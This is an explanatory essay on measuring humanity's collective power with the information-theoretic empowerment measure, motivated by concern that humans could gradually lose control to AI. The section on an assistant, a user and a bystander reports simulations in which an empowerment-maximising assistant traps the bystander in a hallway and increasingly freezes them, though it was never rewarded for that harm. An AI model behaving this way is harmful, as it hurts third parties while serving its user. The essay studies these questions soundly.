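# Measuring the empowerment of humanity as a group agent

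## What empowerment measures and why it assumes a single agent

Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect its own future. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines, and is measured in bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) while looking for something that an animal or a robot could usefully seek when it has no particular task. Creatures seem to pursue very different things, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person. *Empowerment* argues that each of these leaves its owner with more options, and that the measure should capture those options. The idea drew on the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players noticed that having many legal moves helps.

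Each of these examples has a single agent. But part of the recent interest in empowerment comes from a concern about many people, perhaps everyone alive. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, want to measure power partly because humans may gradually lose control to AI systems through many transfers that each look unremarkable. The definition of empowerment has no obvious place for more than one agent.

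### Bits, mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose a panel has two buttons, red and green, and a lamp in another room can show either colour. One person presses a button and a second person watches the lamp. If both buttons are equally likely to be pressed, learning which one was pressed answers one yes-or-no question with even odds, which gives one bit of information. Four equally likely buttons would take two such questions, or two bits, and eight would take three. In general, N equally likely possibilities carry log₂ N bits. Because of the logarithm, bits add when the numbers of possibilities multiply, so two separate panels carry twice as many bits as one.

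Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. If the wiring is perfect, the lamp tells the watcher exactly which button went down, and the mutual information between button and lamp is 1 bit. If a fault makes the lamp show the wrong colour 11% of the time, the watcher still learns something, but only about half a bit. If the lamp flickers at random, the watcher learns nothing. Writing X for the button and Y for the lamp, the formula is

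$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y\mid x')}$$

Here p(x) is how often the person presses each button, and p(y|x) is the chance of each colour given the button. The fraction compares the chance of a colour given this button with its chance overall. If the button doesn't change the chance of that colour, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

So the result depends on two things, the wiring and the habits of whoever presses the buttons. Somebody who presses red nine times in ten, on perfect wiring, conveys only 0.47 bits per press, because the watcher could mostly have guessed. Channel capacity takes the habits out. It is the largest mutual information between input and output, over all ways of choosing the input:

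$$C=\max_{p(x)}I(X;Y)$$

The perfect panel has a capacity of 1 bit and the faulty one about half a bit. These capacities stay the same even if the person at the buttons always presses the same one or never presses any.

Empowerment uses the maximum mutual information because assuming that an agent takes all its actions equally often can understate its control. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent takes all 100 equally often, the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit, which suggests almost no control, even though the agent can choose between two results. The capacity is 1 bit, reached when the agent takes the action with the different effect half the time.

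### The definition, and some cases in bits

To get from panels to agents, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put the agent at both ends of the line. What goes in is a sequence of the agent's actions, and what comes out is the reading of the agent's own sensor some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a_t^n)}I(A_t^n;\,S_{t+n})$$

A is the sequence of n actions starting at time t, and S is the sensor reading n steps later. Empowerment is zero when nothing the agent can do makes a difference it can perceive. In this original version, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let each action depend on what the agent has seen so far, which can raise empowerment but never lower it.

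In a deterministic world, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable states that the agent can reach. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an introduction to the field, derives this result. Each action fixes the agent's sensor reading, so the only uncertainty is over which reading the agent will bring about, and that uncertainty is greatest when all reachable readings are equally likely.

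For example, an agent on a square grid might perceive its own position and have four moves, north, east, south and west. In open space the moves lead to four different squares, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At the dead end of a corridor, three of the moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it was. That leaves two possible results, stepping out and staying put, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Halfway along the corridor, with both ways open, there are three possible results and its empowerment is about 1.58 bits. The agent has the same four moves in every position, so its empowerment varies only because their effects differ.

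*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) gives larger examples of this kind. The agent has a fifth action, doing nothing, so its empowerment for a single step on an open grid is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, which gives 5.93 bits. An immovable box blocks some paths and lowers this figure slightly for a nearby agent, to 5.86 bits at worst. If the agent can push the box, the figure rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can then control where the box ends up as well as where it stands itself.

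This extra control counts only if the agent's sensor detects the box. Otherwise, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent pushes the box just as before. The 2005 definition deliberately covers only control that the agent can perceive. For example, a neurosurgeon may know that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never notice any result, the neuron adds nothing to your empowerment.

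Empowerment also doesn't depend on what the agent wants or does. Capacity depends only on the channel, so an animal that can produce a flash of light visible to its own eyes has some empowerment from that, whether or not the flash is useful. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count this against the measure, since in their view the capability to attain goals is a key part of power. Similarly, a person in a room with four unlocked doors has the same number of bits whether they use the doors or spend all day in an armchair. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are explicit that the maximising behaviour in the formula is a device for scoring the situation, not a prediction of what the human will do.

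You also can't calculate capacity just from a record of what an agent did and what followed, because mutual information is symmetric. You can learn as much about the button from the lamp as you can about the lamp from the button. Empowerment is meant to measure causal influence, so Salge and colleagues require the channel to describe what happens when someone sets the action from outside, with common causes ruled out. Otherwise, a government that raises its spending whenever trade is already picking up would look more powerful than it is.

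### What the definition takes for granted

Klyubin and colleagues divide the world into the agent's actuator (whatever it acts with), its sensor, and "the rest of the system". The measure of empowerment depends heavily on this division.

Empowerment presupposes a single chooser, because maximising over all patterns of action makes sense only if something could adopt any of those patterns. The 2005 papers accordingly describe an agent with "free will", in quotation marks. Empowerment also presupposes a single set of actions for that chooser to pick from. Salge and colleagues point out that one can always write several actuators as one large variable, so the measure can still apply to a body with two arms and a voice. Combining the actuators is harmless in this case because one nervous system controls them all.

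Empowerment also assumes a single observer, which must be the same agent that acts. In the panel example, one party pressed and another watched, but empowerment requires them to be the same party, or at least to share what they see.

Everybody else falls into the rest of the system. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write this out for one human and one robot. The channel from the human's action to the next state is

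$$p(s'\mid s,a_h)=\sum_{a_r}\pi_r(a_r\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_h,a_r)$$

where s is the present state, s′ the next one, and the two a's are the actions of the human and the robot. The term π gives the probability of each robot action. One takes every action open to the robot, weights it by that probability, and averages. For the purposes of the calculation the robot is a kind of weather.

The averaging can change the answer completely. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a switch, they set their switches up or down at the same moment, and a lamp lights if the settings differ. If Ben always leaves his switch down, Anna decides whether the lamp lights, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. If Ben sets his switch by tossing a coin, the lamp is lit half the time whatever Anna does, so she has 0 bits. If she can see Ben's switch before setting her own, she has 1 bit again. The wiring and Anna's abilities are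 the same in all three cases. Individual empowerment, the empowerment of one member of a group, is therefore undefined without an assumption about what the others do and what the member knows about it. If we assume for each person that the other tosses a coin, both have zero empowerment, even though together they control the lamp.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) says that the single-agent formulation does not extend directly to several interacting agents. It instead treats each agent's own actions as the signal and the other agents' actions as noise. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a set of action patterns, one per agent, such that no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing only its own pattern. This is an improvement because the modeller no longer has to choose an assumption about how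 the other agents act; the calculation supplies it. But the method still measures only individual agents, so for the paper's simulated flock of 125 it gives 125 separate empowerment values and no value for the flock as a whole.

### Committees, states and humanity

Which assumption fails depends on the group. A committee of five that votes on motions acts through its resolutions and keeps minutes, so it meets the assumptions about actions and the observer reasonably well, but not the one about the chooser. Applied to the whole committee, the formula maximizes over every pattern of five votes, including patterns that the members could coordinate only by agreeing beforehand.

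*Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) reduces two agents in a shared environment, and one agent with two actuators, to the same diagram. The cases differ because neither of two separate agents can know what the other is doing at that moment, unless both draw on some common source. The paper therefore distinguishes joint capacity, where the members' actions may be correlated, from total capacity, where the members must choose independently.

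A state has something like a chooser in its parliament, ministries and courts, and it observes results through its statistical offices and tax returns. It is harder to say where its actuator ends and the rest of the system begins. An official is part of the actuator when carrying out an order, but part of what the state has to cope with when taking a bribe. Citizens, too, are constantly both part of the actuator and part of the system it acts on. The formula does not specify where to draw the line, yet the number of bits depends on it. Klyubin and colleagues remark in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that "even states" strive for money, power and control, but in that paper they apply the formula only to lone agents moving on a grid.

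Almost all of these assumptions fail for humanity. No person or body chooses on behalf of eight billion people, and nobody selects their combined actions from a set of options. There is also no common sensor, only many observers who see different parts of the result and disagree about what they have seen. The assumption about how other people behave no longer applies, because the agent includes everyone, and this removes one guess from the calculation. The environment then consists of nature and, depending on where one draws the line, machines. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues place their robot in the human's environment. Treating machines as humanity's tools would instead make the robot part of the actuator. The resulting empowerment would be at least as high, because the maximum would then cover the robot's actions too.

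### Three kinds of group

Groups also differ in how far they can choose as a single agent. *The Tripartite Model* (Collins, 2019) sorts them roughly along these lines into collectives, coalitions and combinations.

A collective has a group-level decision procedure, which it operates more or less rationally and which could take moral considerations into account. The United Kingdom is a collective because its institutions make decisions and assign the roles (taxpayer, motorist who keeps left, teacher of a given curriculum) through which people carry them out. A coalition has no such procedure, but its members share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it. Collins's example is conservatives, meaning everyone with certain values and aims across several countries, rather than any conservative party. A combination is any set of agents that is neither a collective nor a coalition. The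 international community is a combination if the phrase means the world's states rather than the United Nations. *Precis of Group Duties*, Collins's summary of the book the model comes from, also classes humankind as a combination.

We can use plainer terms for two of the kinds: a mere collection, which has no procedure for forming or acting on shared aims, and people who coordinate. The usual term for the organised kind is group agent, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use for an organised group that has its own beliefs and aims and can act on them. Collins's collectives are a somewhat wider class because they include groups in which one dictator's attitudes determine the group's attitudes. Collins presents this as a departure from List and Pettit.

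Whether a group is a group agent does not depend on its size or permanence. Collins allows collectives that last a few minutes. A group can also contain group agents without being one, as humanity contains states, companies and the United Nations. In practice, there is no sharp line between people who coordinate and a group agent. Neighbours who clear a flooded road together are coordinating, but once they have elected somebody to run the pumps and agreed to follow her instructions, they are close to being a group agent.

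Collins draws these distinctions to find out which groups can have moral duties, and concludes that only collectives can, because having a duty requires the ability to make a decision. But by the same argument, combinations and coalitions can have other abilities, and often do. For example, a crowd with no common purpose can trample a lawn. If so, humankind may have abilities we could measure even though it cannot decide anything. However, the empowerment formula starts with an agent free to choose its actions, and it is far from clear that an ability should count as power if nobody is in a position to decide to use it.

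Empowerment is defined for a single agent, and four views bear on how to use it to measure the power of a group, up to humanity as a whole. Heitzig and Potham assume that a group's power is purely an aggregate of its members' powers, an axiom they call individualism. A second view treats the group as one agent with many actuators and measures the channel capacity from everyone's actions together to the outcome. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes the "joint empowerment" of communicating agents that form a meta-agent. A third view, which goes back to the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, is that a group can be unfree without being an agent, when its members cannot all do what each of them can do alone. Finally, some hold that only organised groups have control, so a mere collection has none, however much its members can do individually.

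## The view that a group's power is an aggregate of its members' powers

Individualism is the view that a group's power depends only on how much power each member has. It is more plausible than it may sound, because a person's power can depend heavily on other people. For example, a villager may be able to reach a hospital within an hour only because of a road crew and a bus driver. If the bus drivers go on strike, the villager and the neighbours can all do less. An individualist can describe the whole loss by listing what each person can no longer do, and adding a loss of power for the village would count the same loss twice.

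On this view, we can also see which members hold the power. A government may be able to divert rivers and raise armies while most of its subjects cannot choose where to live. If we treat that country as one agent, it looks powerful. Anyone worried about people losing control over their lives needs a measure based on each person's power.

Heitzig and Potham have developed this view in the most detail. They designed their measure as an objective for an AI system that affects many people at once. The measure starts with how well a person could attain each goal, combines these values into one figure for that person, and then combines the figures across the population.

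### From goals to one person's power

Heitzig and Potham represent a goal as a set of states of the world. "I am in Lisbon" is a goal in this sense, and so is "the river is clean". For each goal g, they define the capability C of a person h in state s:

$$C_h^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is not in } g \text{ and nothing further can happen}\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h^{g}(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

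Here s′ is the next state, 𝔼 is the average over the possible next states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts delay. So C is the probability that the person will attain the goal, discounted by how long that takes. A goal already attained scores 1. If γ is 0.9, a goal that she is certain to attain in two steps scores 0.81, and a goal with an even chance of success at the next step and no chance afterwards scores 0.45.

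The probability describes what would happen if the person pursued the goal, whether or not she has it. It comes from a model of how people behave, which can include their mistakes, habits and social norms. The calculation averages over the goals that everyone else might have. This supplies the assumption that was missing when Anna and Ben each had a switch, because Anna's power over the lamp is well defined once the model specifies how Ben is likely to act. But somebody has to supply the model, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate one could lead to wishful thinking, particularly about human behaviour.

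Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of C from six axioms, one of which is that C is zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. Several formulas satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

The next formula combines a person's capabilities into her individual power, in bits:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

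The sum runs over all the goals a person might have. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, as with empowerment in a deterministic world. If a person has four possible goals, attainable with probabilities 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and ζ is 2, the squared probabilities add up to 2.06. This gives log₂ 2.06 ≈ 1.04 bits, roughly the power of someone who can attain either of two goals with certainty.

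The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, because Heitzig and Potham want reliable control to count for more. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The tosses have no outcomes in common, so there are four possible outcomes, and the person can reach any one of them with probability one half by choosing the right toss. If ζ were 1, both choices would give 1 bit. If ζ is 2, the choice between certain outcomes still gives 1 bit, but the choice between coin tosses gives 0.

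Heitzig and Potham's main argument for setting ζ at exactly 2 is symmetry. If a person fully controls which of k outcomes occurs, she has log₂ k bits of power. If the outcome is random whatever she does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They interpret this second case as nature having all the power, and they think the figure should then be as far below zero as full control is above it, which requires ζ = 2. Symmetry is a weak basis for a choice that affects who counts as powerful. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a larger ζ favours a few strong capabilities over a broad range of weaker ones. For example, someone with a 60% chance of achieving each of three goals has more power than someone certain to achieve one goal if ζ is 2, but less if ζ is 3.

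Extra options can also reduce individual power, because people make mistakes. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person picks from a menu and becomes less likely to choose the option she wants as the menu grows. If her rationality parameter is 3 and ζ is 2, her power peaks at 19 options, when she gets the one she wants about half the time.

### From persons to a population

Heitzig and Potham then combine everyone's individual power into an aggregate, P:

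$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Each person contributes a term that measures lack of power. If ξ is 1, someone with 0 bits of power contributes 1, someone with 1 bit contributes ½, and someone with 2 bits contributes ¼. P is the negative logarithm of the total, so it rises as these terms shrink.

Suppose two people have 1 bit each. Their terms add up to 1, so P is 0. If one has 2 bits and the other has none, the terms are ¼ and 1, and P is −log₂ 1.25, or about −0.32. The total is 2 bits in both cases, but P is lower when the power is unequal.

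| Individual powers (bits) | Plain sum | P when ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | −0.32 |
| 10, 0 | 10 | −0.001 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | −1 |

Giving the stronger person 10 bits still does not bring P back to 0, and no larger number would. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to k others who start with 1 bit each can make up for it, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 1, this rules out compensation by one other person's gain, but two others could outweigh the loss if each rose above 2 bits. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to everyone else alive would require a ξ of about 33. Heitzig and Potham accept that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

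The formula follows from nine axioms. The "Individualism" axiom (P0) requires P to depend only on the individual powers. Others require that P stays the same when people swap powers, that it rises when one person's power rises and nobody else's changes, and that it rises when power passes from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order. The "Disempowerment Focus" axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves P unchanged.

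Heitzig and Potham choose these axioms based on the incentives they want to give the AI system. Individualism is one of their starting principles, and they don't argue for it separately, though a footnote mentions that one could instead define power for groups with collective goals. P therefore ranks situations by how desirable they are. It gives strange results as a measure of what a group can do, because adding anyone who is less than all-powerful lowers it. The last row of the table shows that four people with 1 bit each score lower than two. A village of 500 such people scores about −8, and eight billion score about −32.

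Averaging the terms instead of adding them could fix this, but it would violate Disempowerment Focus. The problem does not arise for a fixed population, because averaging would shift every value of P by the same amount. Comparing humanity now with humanity a century ago is harder because the number of people has changed.

The bits in P also differ from bits of channel capacity, which add up when two systems are independent. Suppose two people each have 1 bit of power at work and, independently, 1 bit at home. P is 0 for work alone and 0 for home alone. When work and home are combined, each person has 2 bits and P is 1. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they cannot require P to be additive when there are several people.

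These problems affect the formula for P, not axiom P0. An individualist could instead use the plain sum of members' powers, which grows with the population and adds up across independent parts of life but ignores inequality. All individualists must accept that if each member's power is the same in two situations, the group's power is too. To refute individualism, a critic needs two situations in which each member's power is the same but the group's power differs.

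### Four reasons for individualism, tested on power

In political philosophy, Andreas Schmidt's *Does collective unfreedom matter?* gives a fuller defence of the corresponding view about freedom, that a society's freedom is an aggregate of its members' overall freedom. The aggregate may give extra weight to the least free, so a formula like P would qualify. Schmidt remarks that the other principles of many theorists of freedom, including Herbert Spencer and John Rawls, commit them to this view, but that hardly anyone argues for it. The defence is part of a reply to Cohen, and Schmidt handles Cohen's locked room case by changing the account of individual freedom. Schmidt gives four reasons for the view, some of which carry over to power better than others.

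Simplicity is the least important reason for this view, as Schmidt agrees. An individualist needs only one kind of thing that can be free, a person. But individual measures of power are complicated, because a population of a million requires a million calculations, each with its own assumption about the other 999,999 people.

Schmidt's next reason is that freedom is valuable because it is valuable for individuals. It lets them live by their own idea of a good life and revise that idea, and respecting their freedom is a way of respecting them. Even if some organised groups are autonomous in a sense, Schmidt doubts that this makes freedom valuable for them, since they may lack moral standing. This is a good reason to care mainly about the power of individuals, but it does not settle how much power a group has. We can measure an army's firepower without supposing that firepower is good for the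 army, or for anybody. The argument is therefore more relevant to Heitzig and Potham, who are choosing what an AI system should promote, than to someone trying to find out whether humanity is losing control.

The third reason is the liberal fear, voiced by Isaiah Berlin, that people who start by praising individual freedom may switch to the freedom of a collective and then use it to justify coercing individuals. Schmidt concludes that we should be slow to abandon individualism, while granting that the fear does not logically establish it. When applied to power, the fear can also count against individualism, because liberals who want to limit the state's power need to know how much it has. An individualist could answer that the state's power is really the power of its ministers, judges and police officers. This answer works well for an order that one minister can give alone, but less well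 for a law that needs two chambers and a court, because each person involved may have only a small chance of bringing the law about. The liberal fear is still a reason not to treat a gain in collective power as compensation for what individuals have lost.

Schmidt's last reason is the Selection Problem. If groups have freedom of their own, we have to decide which groups to count. One person may belong to a social class, a religious community, the community of hip hop fans and the set of people who share her surname. Ten people can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and 33 people can form more groups than there are people alive. Individualists have a simple rule, which is to count a collective freedom only when it is also a freedom for individuals. In Schmidt's example, Tim can skate in a formation only if others join in, but the freedom to take part is still his, so the measure of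 his own freedom already includes it.

This is the strongest of the four reasons when the aim is to combine the power of a society's groups and members into a single total. Such a total would need a rule for excluding groups such as people with the same surname, and it might count the same ability many times. The problem is much less serious for someone measuring humanity's power, because the group is already specified.

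Individualists also have to choose which goals to count for each person. Heitzig and Potham admit that a list can distort the results if it divides some goals more finely than others. If a list has fifty goals about kinds of tea and one about having a home, a homeless person who can get all those teas will look powerful. Heitzig and Potham suggest counting every possible state of the world as a goal, which removes the need for a list, but the results then depend on how finely the model divides the world into states.

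### An assistant, a user and a bystander

An individualist measure has to include every member, because helping one person can reduce another's power. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, produced this effect in simulations. Two people, a user and a bystander, move around a small grid with walls and boxes. Each earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and one person's success does not reduce the other's reward. An assistant that cannot see their goals learns by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment.

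In one layout, the assistant pushes a box to the right, which increases the user's empowerment but traps the bystander by blocking a hallway. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. The bystander also lost empowerment in example layouts where the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, where it could move any box without being on the grid, and where it could also freeze the bystander for four time steps. In the last case, the assistant froze the bystander more often as training went on, although nobody had rewarded it for harming the bystander.

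The effect appeared when the objective was an estimate of empowerment, and also with each of three simpler measures of how varied the user's future positions could be. Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment by calculating the mutual information as if the user moved at random, because the user's future behavior is unknown to the assistant. This estimate can be lower than the channel capacity.

Yang and colleagues then created 110 variants of the hallway layout by moving the key and the goals. In this layout, each person must pick up the key before the goal yields a reward. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the variants. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the assistant could not push the box there.

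The figure of 106 out of 110 is weak evidence of how common the effect is. All the variants have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and the assistant's objective doesn't depend on the goals, so its task hardly changes from one variant to the next. Yang and colleagues say the effect requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time. The variants do provide good evidence that the bystander's loss doesn't come from a conflict between the two people's goals, since it occurred both when their goals differed and when they were the same.

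For the 106 layouts with disempowerment, Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment then increased in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward than with the assistant that served only the user, but the user earned less. Whether this is an improvement depends on whose interests the assistant should serve, which Yang and colleagues leave open.

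So a plain sum, with no aversion to inequality, was enough to protect the bystander in these layouts, but it would not always be. If blocking the hallway took the user from 1 bit to 4 and the bystander from 1 bit to 0, the sum would rise from 2 to 4 and the assistant would block it, whereas with ξ = 1, P would fall from 0 to about −0.09. The experiment does not test individualism itself, because Yang and colleagues did not compare the sum with a measure of what the two people could do together.

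The paper's terminology can hide this gap. Yang and colleagues call the sum "joint empowerment" and credit the idea to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. But van der Heiden and colleagues define joint empowerment as the capacity from all the agents' actions together to the next state of the world, and describe it as a measure of the agents' collective empowerment "if seen as a single organism".

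The capacity of a group's joint action can be larger or smaller than the sum of its members' individual capacities. Anna and Ben's joint action has a capacity of 1 bit, because their one lamp is either on or off. Their individual capacities add up to 0 bits if each expects the other to toss a coin, but to 2 bits if each expects the other to leave the switch down.

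## The view that a group is one agent with many actuators

Another way to measure Anna and Ben's power is to count only the 1 bit of capacity their joint action has over the lamp, and treat how they divide it as a separate matter. On this view, a group is a single agent whose actuators are people.

This view avoids two odd results of Heitzig and Potham's aggregate. A new member can never lower the group's capacity, because the group could always have her carry on as she did before she joined. And if a group controls two unconnected things, its capacity in bits is the sum of the two capacities. But somebody must decide how closely the members' actions may depend on one another, and that choice can change the measured capacity enormously.

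### Two agents, one environment

Telephone engineers study a similar problem, in which many phones transmit to one mast at once. They want to know how much information can get through when the signals interfere, and they call such a system a multiple-access channel. Capdepuy and colleagues use it to model two agents, A and B, whose actions together determine the next state of their environment, Y.

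The same model describes two agents or one agent with two arms. In both cases, the actions affect sensors only through the environment, so the capacity from the actions to the environment is an upper limit on what any observer could notice. The probabilities p(y|a,b) describe the environment completely, and they are the same whether one brain chooses both a and b or two brains choose one each.

The only difference between two people and one brain is that two people need something shared to coordinate their actions, such as a signal they both see or a plan they both remember. Capdepuy and colleagues represent everything shared in this way as a common variable, C, and assume that any correlation between the two agents' actions comes through it. To simplify the problem, they consider a single step from a fixed starting state and let both agents see the whole result. They warn that their findings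 may not extend to environments with memory or to more than two agents.

Total capacity, for members who choose independently, and joint capacity, for members whose actions may be correlated, differ only in the patterns over which one takes the maximum:

$$C_{\text{total}}=\max_{p(a)\,p(b)}I(A,B;Y)\qquad C_{\text{joint}}=\max_{p(a,b)}I(A,B;Y)$$

Joint capacity is never lower, because independent patterns are among those it covers.

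A further quantity, the capacity region, describes how two agents can divide control between them. It is the set of pairs of rates, in bits, that satisfy

$$R_A\le I(A;Y\mid B)\qquad R_B\le I(B;Y\mid A)\qquad R_A+R_B\le I(A,B;Y)$$

I(A;Y|B) is the information that A's action gives about the outcome to someone who already knows B's action. Each agent has its own limit, and the pair has a limit on the sum.

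### From separate lamps to a lamp that needs agreement

Capdepuy and colleagues classify channels by how coordination affects them. In a non-interfering channel, each agent controls something of its own. If Anna's switch works one lamp and Ben's works another, there are four possible results. Each person can use a full bit whatever the other does, so the pair has 2 bits with or without coordination. Making their choices depend on each other could only reduce the variety of results.

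The lamp that lights when the settings differ, a rule engineers call XOR, is a weakly interfering channel. Both capacities are 1 bit, since the lamp has only two states and one person can make them equally likely by tossing a coin. Coordination still helps if Anna and Ben want equal influence and neither can see the other's switch. If they act independently, each can have at most about 0.21 bits, because each one's choices obscure the effect of the other's. If they take turns, with one holding still while the other chooses, each has a full bit half the time, or 0.5 bits on average.

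In a strongly interfering channel, coordination raises the capacity itself. The example in the paper amounts to a lamp that is reliable only when the switches match. It is on if both are up and off if both are down, and if they differ it comes on at random half the time. Suppose Anna's switch is up with probability a and Ben's, independently, with probability b. Then

$$I(A,B;Y)=h\!\left(\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right)-(a+b-2ab)$$

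Here h(p) is the information, in bits, in the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The first term measures how varied the lamp's behaviour is. The second is the probability that the switches differ, in which case the lamp's behaviour is pure noise. The best independent pattern is for both to toss fair coins, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. If the switches always match, the noise disappears and the pair has 1 bit.

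This lamp also shows that a group's capacity can exceed the sum of its members' capacities. If Ben never moves his switch, Anna has 0.32 bits, which is the most she can have under any assumption about him. Ben's maximum is also 0.32 bits. Their individual capacities therefore add up to at most 0.64 bits, but together they can have one bit.

A milder case is a dial that shows whether 0, 1 or 2 of the two switches are up, known in engineering as the binary erasure multiple-access channel. If Anna and Ben each toss a fair coin to set their switch, the dial shows 1 half the time and 0 and 2 a quarter of the time each, so it carries 1.5 bits of information about the switches. If they coordinate, they can make all three numbers equally likely, which raises this to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Without coordination, if one of them sends a full bit, the other can send at most half a bit.

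| What the two switches control | Total capacity (bits) | Joint capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate lamps | 2 | 2 |
| One lamp, lit if the settings differ | 1 | 1 |
| A dial that counts the switches that are up | 1.5 | 1.585 |
| One lamp, reliable only if the settings match | 0.5 | 1 |

Capdepuy and colleagues found the same classes among agents that move. They put two agents on a row of tiles and had them move at the same time. The agents cannot share a tile, and if both head for the same empty one, a random one of them gets it. When each agent can only step left or right, both capacities are 2 bits at every starting distance in the study.

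This changes if the agents can also stay put. With one empty tile between them, there are nine combinations of moves, eight of which each lead to a different, certain result. In the ninth, both agents step into the gap, and the outcome is picked at random from two results that other combinations produce with certainty. Coordinated agents can avoid that combination and choose among the eight results, which gives them a capacity of 3 bits. Independent agents can rule it out only if one of them never steps into the gap, and their capacity is 2.92 bits. Agents that start side by side have 2.5 bits without coordination and 2.58 with it. Agents that start two tiles apart cannot collide, and have 3.17 bits either way.

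### What a little coordination buys

One can also measure coordination in bits, as the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Capdepuy and colleagues expected the gain in capacity to be no larger than the coordination that produced it. This held for most of the channels they examined, but not for the dial, where reaching the joint capacity takes 0.082 bits of coordination and the gain is 0.085 bits. They were unsure why, but guessed that the shared information somehow counts twice.

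A short calculation explains most of this puzzling result. Suppose each switch is up half the time and the two match with probability ½ + ε. The coordination is then 1 − h(½ + ε), which is about 2.9ε² for small ε, and the gain is ε minus that amount. Because ε² is much smaller than ε when ε is small, a little coordination produces a much larger gain. If the switches match 51% of the time instead of 50%, the pair gains 0.0097 bits from 0.0003 bits of coordination, a ratio of more than thirty to one. The gain is greatest when they match two thirds of the time, but by then the ratio has fallen to the earlier figures of 0.085 bits gained from 0.082 bits of coordination.

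Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2016), in *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC*, prove a general result of this kind. They add a "cooperation facilitator", a go-between that exchanges a limited number of bits with each sender before transmission. For a class of channels that includes the dial, the capacity gained per bit from the go-between grows without limit as the number of bits shrinks towards zero. An earlier paper, *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014), constructs a sequence of ever larger channels in which the gain grows faster than any polynomial function of the rate at which the senders share information.

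The lamp that needs matching switches behaves similarly. Matching the switches 60% of the time takes 0.03 bits of coordination and adds 0.1 bits of capacity, while matching them every time takes a full bit and adds only half a bit. If real groups are like this, even a rough common understanding could give them a worthwhile part of the capacity that perfect coordination would.

### How far apart the two capacities can be

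To find out how much coordination can add, Capdepuy and colleagues searched channels with two switches and four possible outcomes. They allowed only probabilities that are multiples of a quarter, which leaves 35 possible distributions for each of the four switch settings, or 35⁴ = 1,500,625 channels. Joint capacity was never more than twice total capacity, a limit that the lamp that needs matching switches reaches. They also found no exceptions when they searched with other numbers of actions and outcomes. They mention an earlier conjecture that a similar limit holds for senders who can see what the receiver gets.

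The limit does not hold in general. *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* (Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues, 2022) constructs a channel from a guessing game. Anna and Ben each submit a number and a guess at the other's number. If both guesses are right, a screen shows the two numbers. Otherwise it shows a random pair. If the numbers run from 1 to 10 and Anna and Ben coordinate perfectly, they can put any of 100 results on the screen, which is 6.64 bits. If they have to choose independently, their total capacity is only about 1.5 bits. The joint capacity grows without bound as more numbers are allowed.

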